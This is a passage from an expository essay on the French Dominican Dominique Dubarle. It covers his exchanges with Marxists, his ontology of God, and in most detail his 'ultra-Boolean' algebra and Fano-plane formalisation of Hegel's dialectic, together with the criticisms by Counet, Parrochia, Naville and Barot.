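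But Urdánoz had a better case against Dubarle's treatment of the Marxist dialectic of nature, the theory that matter develops through internal conflicts. Dubarle presented it as a possible third stage of scientific explanation, after classical determinism and the probabilities of quantum mechanics. He conceded that it was still an intuition, without laws that physicists accepted, but offered to help give it a scientific basis when, by his own rule for miracles, he should have waited for the data.

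The Communist newspaper *L'Humanité* attacked Dubarle from the other side, calling him a man of science with a *foi de charbonnier*, the unquestioning faith of a simple believer. Marxist critics accused him of fideism, the view that faith does not need reasons. Dubarle replied that he freely chose Love, which is God, and remained fully himself in doing so. Faith of this kind was not a system of rewards and punishments imposed from outside. This is a good answer to the claim that religion makes people less free, but it does not meet the charge of fideism, because a free choice can still be arbitrary.

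His second lecture, on practice and morals, caused trouble among Catholics too. He said that Marxists had a real morality and were sometimes more honest than many Catholics, and the Carmelite Philippe de la Trinité criticised him harshly over atheist ethics. Dubarle called himself a free-thinking Catholic and said he had not come to convert anyone. He was less hopeful about the results than his tone suggests. Later in the book he wrote that dialogue was possible only between some Catholics and some Marxists, and he complained that the Marxists broke the rules and wanted only to impose their ideology. This reads more like an honest report on a disappointing attempt at dialogue than the retreat Urdánoz took it for.

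### Being and God

The charge of fideism raises the question of what one can say about God through reason. Dubarle's late work bears on this question more directly than his reply to the Marxists did. *Dieu avec l'être* ("God with being", 1986) brings together studies of Parmenides, Plato, Aristotle, Augustine and Thomas Aquinas, in which he tried to clarify and defend the idea of being on which Christian thinkers had based a philosophical account of God.

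The book is subtitled an essay in *ontologie théologale*, the project he had begun with Augustine. French theologians use *théologal* mainly for faith, hope and charity, the virtues directed directly at God, whereas *théologique* covers any reasoning about God. The rarer word fits a study of being that starts with God in view, rather than one that first completes a theory of ordinary things and then adds God as their cause.

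Dubarle can hardly have written the volume as a reply to Jean-Luc Marion's much-discussed *Dieu sans l'être* ("God without being", 1982), although its title looks like one. Most of the volume consists of older articles, and the long study of Augustine came out a year before Marion's book. Marion argued that even the concept of being puts limits on God. He drew on Martin Heidegger, who had complained that Western metaphysics reduced God to the highest of beings. Thomas offers a possible defence, since he held that God is not one being among others but being itself, on which everything else depends. A follower of Marion would answer that this still uses a human concept to decide in advance what God can be.

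Dubarle also wrote on ontology in Kant, who set limits on what reason may claim about God. IxTheo lists that study with an introduction by the philosopher Jean Greisch. Dubarle's *L'ontologie de Thomas d'Aquin* was published posthumously.

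## Logic and the algebra of Hegel's concept

Dubarle was publishing on logic well before most of his books on science and God. His 1948 article on Cavaillès probably ran over two issues, since the *Table des auteurs* (1948) of the Revue de métaphysique et de morale lists it in two parts, more than a hundred pages apart. Cavaillès had ended his last text by calling for a philosophy of the concept to replace the philosophy of consciousness, and describing the growth of mathematics as a dialectic. He was thinking of how one mathematical theory makes the next one necessary, though his language sounds like Hegel's. Dubarle's own algebra of dialectic came about twenty years later.

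Dubarle's work with planners and strategists led him more directly to that algebra. In *Avant propos*, the mathematician Marc Barbut (1989) recalls that Dubarle drafted the definitions of classical logic and Boolean algebra for the operational research society's terminology commission in the early 1960s. Dubarle often told his colleagues there that classical logic might be enough for a mathematician's proofs but not for the reasoning of people who make decisions. He said much the same at Guilbaud's seminar, where participants discussed the new French nuclear force, the Cuban missile crisis and escalation. Game theory, which he had used freely in 1948, rests on a logic in which every statement is either true or false. He now thought that this logic could not describe how people argue when a conflict carries very great risks.

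Barbut reports this as a conviction and gives no argument for it. Game theory can already handle uncertainty with probabilities while keeping its proofs two-valued, so risk alone does not require a new logic. Dubarle began a large work on the subject but completed only the first part, which was published in 1989, after his death. According to Barbut, he believed that any generalised logic should first pass the test of putting Hegel's dialectic into mathematical form.

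### The book with André Doz

Dubarle presented his version in "Logique formalisante et logique hégélienne", a paper in a volume from Jean Hyppolite's seminar on Hegel at the Collège de France. Sources date the volume to 1968 or 1970. The later date is more likely, because the seminar ran through the 1967–68 academic year. He gave a fuller account in *Logique et dialectique* (1972), which he wrote with the Hegel scholar André Doz.

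It is unclear how the two men divided the work on the book, but the algebra is almost certainly Dubarle's. He had set out its main parts alone in the seminar paper, and the later critics Jean-Michel Counet and Daniel Parrochia credit him with it.

For Hegel, a concept is the content of an act of thinking, and it develops through three moments: the universal (U), the particular (P) and the singular (S). Counet (2012), in *La formalisation de la dialectique de Hegel*, explains them through genus, species and individual. "Animal" is general and abstract because it fits countless different creatures. "Horse" is narrower, and Bucephalus, Alexander the Great's horse, is narrower still. Only Bucephalus is fully real, and he has both the genus and the species in him. Hegel therefore treats the singular as the completed whole, and the universal and the particular as stages toward it.

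The same pattern shapes Hegel's entire system. Logic is its universal moment, nature its particular and spirit its singular. Logic divides again into being, essence and concept. Parrochia (1990), in *Formalisations booléenne et intuitionniste de la logique hégélienne*, labels these (U, U), (U, P) and (U, S), and the next level would need three letters.

Hegel's logic is hard to put into symbols, despite this regular pattern. It is also meant as an account of reality, it seems to reject the rule against contradictions, and its end returns to its beginning. Its three moments exist only within one another, which is difficult to show with separate symbols written side by side. Hegel thought that formal calculation belonged to the understanding, which separates things, and that only reason could grasp them as a living whole.

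Emmanuel Barot (2010), in *La dualité de Lautman contre la négativité de Hegel*, quotes Doz and Dubarle's reply. They regarded logic as "a mathematics common to all rational thought", to which philosophy must also submit, and argued that any regularity in a discourse can be expressed mathematically. This is reasonable, but it guarantees only that some pattern in Hegel can be put into symbols, and that pattern might leave out what Hegel cared about most.

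They also formalised only one of the three ways thought moves in the *Science of Logic*. Thought moves by passing from one thing to another in the part on being, by reflection in the part on essence, and by development in the part on the concept. They chose development, which they considered the most universal. They used a logic of terms, in the style of the nineteenth-century logicians George Boole and Ernst Schröder, because they thought Hegel was concerned with the inner structure of concepts rather than the truth values of sentences.

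### Building the algebra

In Dubarle's algebra, U and P do not overlap. The example of genus and species can mislead because horses are a subclass of animals. U and P are easier to think of as two parts of what Bucephalus is, with U the part he shares with every animal and P the part that makes him a horse. S is both parts together.

Three terms cannot form a Boolean algebra. Any two terms must have an intersection, and since U and P share nothing, theirs must be empty. Dubarle therefore added a null term, Λ, which works like zero. He and Doz acknowledged that this went "against Hegel", but they wanted to free a mathematical power that they thought lay paralysed in his text. S became the whole, and U and P became complements, each made up of everything in S outside the other.

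Parrochia shows how to write the four terms as pairs of digits. The first digit can stand for the universal part and the second for the particular part, with 1 meaning present and 0 meaning absent.

| Term | Pair | Complement |
|---|---|---|
| Λ, null term | (0,0) | S |
| P, particular | (0,1) | U |
| U, universal | (1,0) | P |
| S, singular | (1,1) | Λ |

To find an intersection (∩), multiply the pairs digit by digit. For a union (∪), take the larger digit in each place. For a complement, written with a prime mark, change every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0. Thus:

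- U ∩ P = (1×0, 0×1) = (0,0) = Λ
- U ∪ P = (1,1) = S
- U′ = (0,1) = P

Complements alone do not give a dialectic, because Hegel's second negation is supposed to produce something new. The complement of U is P, and the complement of P is U, so negating U twice just returns U.

Dubarle solved this by making the first negation a double operation. One half, which he called deposition, intersects U with P and leaves Λ. The other half takes the complement of U and gives P. He wrote the whole step as U → (Λ, P). The universal loses its standing as a universal and at the same time turns into its opposite. Counet compares this to a tearing apart, in which U leaves a gap behind when it becomes something definite, and links the operation to Hegel's term for alienation.

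The next step has to lead from Λ and P to S. Simply joining them does not work, since Λ ∪ P = (0,1), which is only P. Dubarle again used two operations:

- the complement of Λ, which is S
- an operation he called *relèvement* ("raising"), which joins P with U and also gives S

Raising, the dual of deposition, consists of taking a term's complement, deposing it, and taking the complement of the result. The complement of P is U, which is deposed to Λ, and the complement of Λ is S, so raising P gives S. Raising any term X gives X ∪ U. Together, deposition and raising are Dubarle's model of *Aufhebung*, Hegel's word for a change that cancels something and also preserves it at a higher level.

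This return to S is the weakest part of the construction, because neither operation derives S from Λ and P alone. The complement of Λ is S only because Dubarle fixed S as the whole in advance, and raising brings back the U that the first step had emptied. Barot also finds that the authors do not clearly justify the general form of raising.

Dubarle then extended the scheme to any term A by dividing it into a universal part, ΔA = A ∩ U, and a particular part, ∇A = A ∩ P. The two parts always add up to A:

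A = A ∩ S = A ∩ (U ∪ P) = (A ∩ U) ∪ (A ∩ P) = ΔA ∪ ∇A

ΔA and ∇A are also disjoint, because their intersection lies inside U ∩ P, which is empty. Barot describes the pair as a logical model of a contradiction inside a concept.

Here is a small example, which is not one of Dubarle's. Let the whole contain the numbers 1 to 4, with 1 and 2 in U and 3 and 4 in P, and let A contain 1 and 3. Then ΔA is {1} and ∇A is {3}. Deposing {1} leaves nothing, and the complement of {1} within A is {3}. Raising {3} adds everything in U, and keeping only the members of A gives {1, 3}, which is A. Every concept can therefore go through the same movement, provided that each negation stays within that concept.

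Doz and Dubarle called the system an "ultra-Boolean" algebra of rank 2. It is less novel than its name suggests, because Δ and ∇ are only intersections with two fixed terms and can be defined in an ordinary Boolean algebra by marking one element as U. The result is surprising because Dubarle had wanted to go beyond two-valued logic, yet every classical law still holds in this four-term algebra.

### Seven points

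Dubarle knew that he was still calculating with separate, finite terms, a kind of thinking that Hegel considered inferior. He tried to go further with projective geometry, in which parallel lines meet at points at infinity. Placing a 1 in front of each pair gives four finite points, Λ = (1,0,0), P = (1,0,1), U = (1,1,0) and S = (1,1,1). (Parrochia swaps U and P, which does not affect the geometry.) Dubarle interpreted the three points that begin with 0, (0,0,1), (0,1,0) and (0,1,1), as the particular, universal and singular in their infinite form.

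Together they form the Fano plane, the smallest projective plane, with seven points and seven lines. Three points lie on a line if their digits add to zero in every place, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The line through Λ and U, for example, meets infinity at (0,1,0), the infinite universal. Λ has no infinite counterpart, so only Hegel's original three moments remain at infinity.

Parrochia admires the construction but considers it partly arbitrary, since the term Dubarle had to add for the algebra conveniently disappears in the geometry. Also, all the lines of a projective plane are alike, and a mathematician may choose any of them as the line at infinity. The link with Hegel's infinite therefore comes from Dubarle's labels, not from the geometry.

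### Three moments or four

Hegel normally counts three moments, but Dubarle found a passage near the end of the *Science of Logic* that allows four. Hegel says there that anyone who insists on counting can count the negative twice, as the first negation and as "absolute negativity", so that what was third becomes fourth. Barot and Counet both cite the passage in support of Dubarle, and Counet concludes that adding Λ was not simply an act of force against Hegel.

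The passage supports the number four better than it supports Λ. Hegel's absolute negativity is the second negative, which turns the first negation back towards a positive result, but Dubarle's Λ appears earlier, alongside P, when the universal first divides. Counet makes the related objection that, for Hegel, absolute negativity is an active force that works inside everything that exists and produces something new, whereas Λ is an empty term, and adding it to any term leaves that term unchanged.

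Dubarle's defenders could reply that the activity lies in the operations of deposition and raising, and that Λ only marks what deposition leaves behind. That is a fair reading of the algebra, but someone still has to decide to apply the operations. Nothing in U = (1,0) forces it to become P, whereas Hegel claimed that a one-sided thought drives itself into its opposite.

Counet still values the attempt because Dubarle tried to do justice to Hegel's main insights without copying him slavishly, and because a model with its own firm rules lets readers test Hegel instead of just accepting him. Of the three other formalisations he compares it with, Counet finds Dubarle's much more ambitious than Michael Kosok's, which had treated a thing and its negation as mutually dependent. He criticises Clark Butler's for losing the way negation arises from the thought itself, and thinks that Gotthard Günther,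 a philosopher who also worked in cybernetics, went furthest. The Montreal philosopher Yvon Gauthier reviewed Dubarle and Doz's book in *Logique et Dialectique* (1974). He was a demanding reader on this subject and, according to Counet, had refused to accept Kosok's central formula as Hegelian.

### Ghost positions and the excluded middle

Parrochia's objections are more technical. If Hegel's system divides into three at every level, level *n* has 3ⁿ positions, but Dubarle's algebra requires 4ⁿ. This leaves 1 surplus position at the first level, 7 at the second and 37 at the third, which Parrochia calls phantom positions. At the second level they include pairs such as (Λ, U), the universal moment of nothing, for which Hegel has no chapter.

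Hegel also does not always divide by three. Parrochia points out that there are four figures of the syllogism, that the idea of the true and the idea of the good form a pair, and that knowledge of the true then splits into analytic and synthetic. He compares Dubarle's formalism to a badly cut garment. One could leave the surplus positions empty and treat the algebra as a pattern for single transitions rather than a map of the entire system. This would save the algebra but make it much less interesting, because it would no longer explain why Hegel's system has the shape it does.

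The sociologist Pierre Naville questioned the use of Boolean algebra altogether. According to Parrochia, he argued that a Boolean complement expresses contrariety, not contradiction. Parrochia replies that Dubarle never relied on the complement alone, since his first negation combines it with an intersection. This answers the objection as it applies to Dubarle's construction, but it does not show that Hegel meant this combination by contradiction.

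Naville's other objection is harder to answer. Boolean logic keeps the law of excluded middle, by which a term and its complement always make up the whole, and Hegel rejected that law. Dubarle depends on it, because he obtains the singular from the equation U ∪ U′ = S. The formula A = ΔA ∪ ∇A may offer a partial defence. Hegel complained of a missing third, the thing itself that has both opposed sides, and the formula does provide something like that. But it only reassembles A from parts that never conflicted, which is a much weaker idea than Hegel's.

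Parrochia's alternative starts from intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. He drops Λ and puts the three remaining terms in order, with P at the bottom, U in the middle and S at the top. He then uses two different negations:

1. The first takes the largest term whose overlap with U is no more than P, the bottom. That term is P.
2. The second takes the smallest term that, joined with P, gives the top. That term is S.

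The movement from U to P to S therefore needs no extra term, and there are exactly 3, 9 and 27 positions at the first three levels. The law of excluded middle fails, as Naville would wish, because U joined with its first negation is only U. However, P now serves as zero, which is odd for a moment that should be more definite than the universal. The scheme also still divides into three at every level. Parrochia suggests treating each position as a group of meanings, which may give the flexibility he wants, but he does not work this out for Hegel's irregular chapters. He also accepts that his version cannot be extended to projective geometry as Dubarle's can.

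### Lautman and later uses

Barot used the algebra to ask whether formalising a dialectic destroys it. He compared Hegel with Albert Lautman, a philosopher of mathematics and friend of Cavaillès. Lautman started from pairs of opposed notions, such as local and global, and thought that mathematical theories establish how the two sides connect. He took the pairs as given, whereas Hegel had to produce the opposition from a single beginning that negates itself.

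Barot then recast Dubarle's two steps as a square in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the arrows between them. Two paths lead from U to S, one through Λ and the other through P, and both give the same result. Fernando Zalamea had already proposed putting Lautman's ideas into category theory. Barot concluded that the formal versions don't clearly distinguish the two philosophers, although they disagree about where opposition comes from. He attributed the loss of this distinction to Dubarle's decision to treat the negative as a duality.

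The conclusion is plausible, but the square is weak evidence for it. Barot calls the square a pullback, which requires more than that two paths agree. If the arrows are the algebra's own inclusions, the pullback of Λ and P over S is their intersection, which is Λ rather than U. Barot therefore has to assume other arrows, and he admits that his version is halfway between a metaphor and the start of a real formalisation. A diagram this loose can easily make two philosophies look alike. The algebra itself is better evidence, because U and P are a matched pair from the outset and exchanging them changes none of the Boolean laws.

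The Greek book *Επιστημολογία της Λογικής* ("Epistemology of Logic") has a section on Dubarle near one on L. Rogowski, who also tried to formalise dialectic. *Dominique Dubarle and Projective Geometry* (2008) describes his geometry as a test of whether concepts fit together rationally, and applies it to Hegel's philosophy of religion. The article also suggests a projective interpretation of the world that a believer could then reinterpret in faith. Such a test might show that an account of God is incoherent, but a coherent account could still be false.
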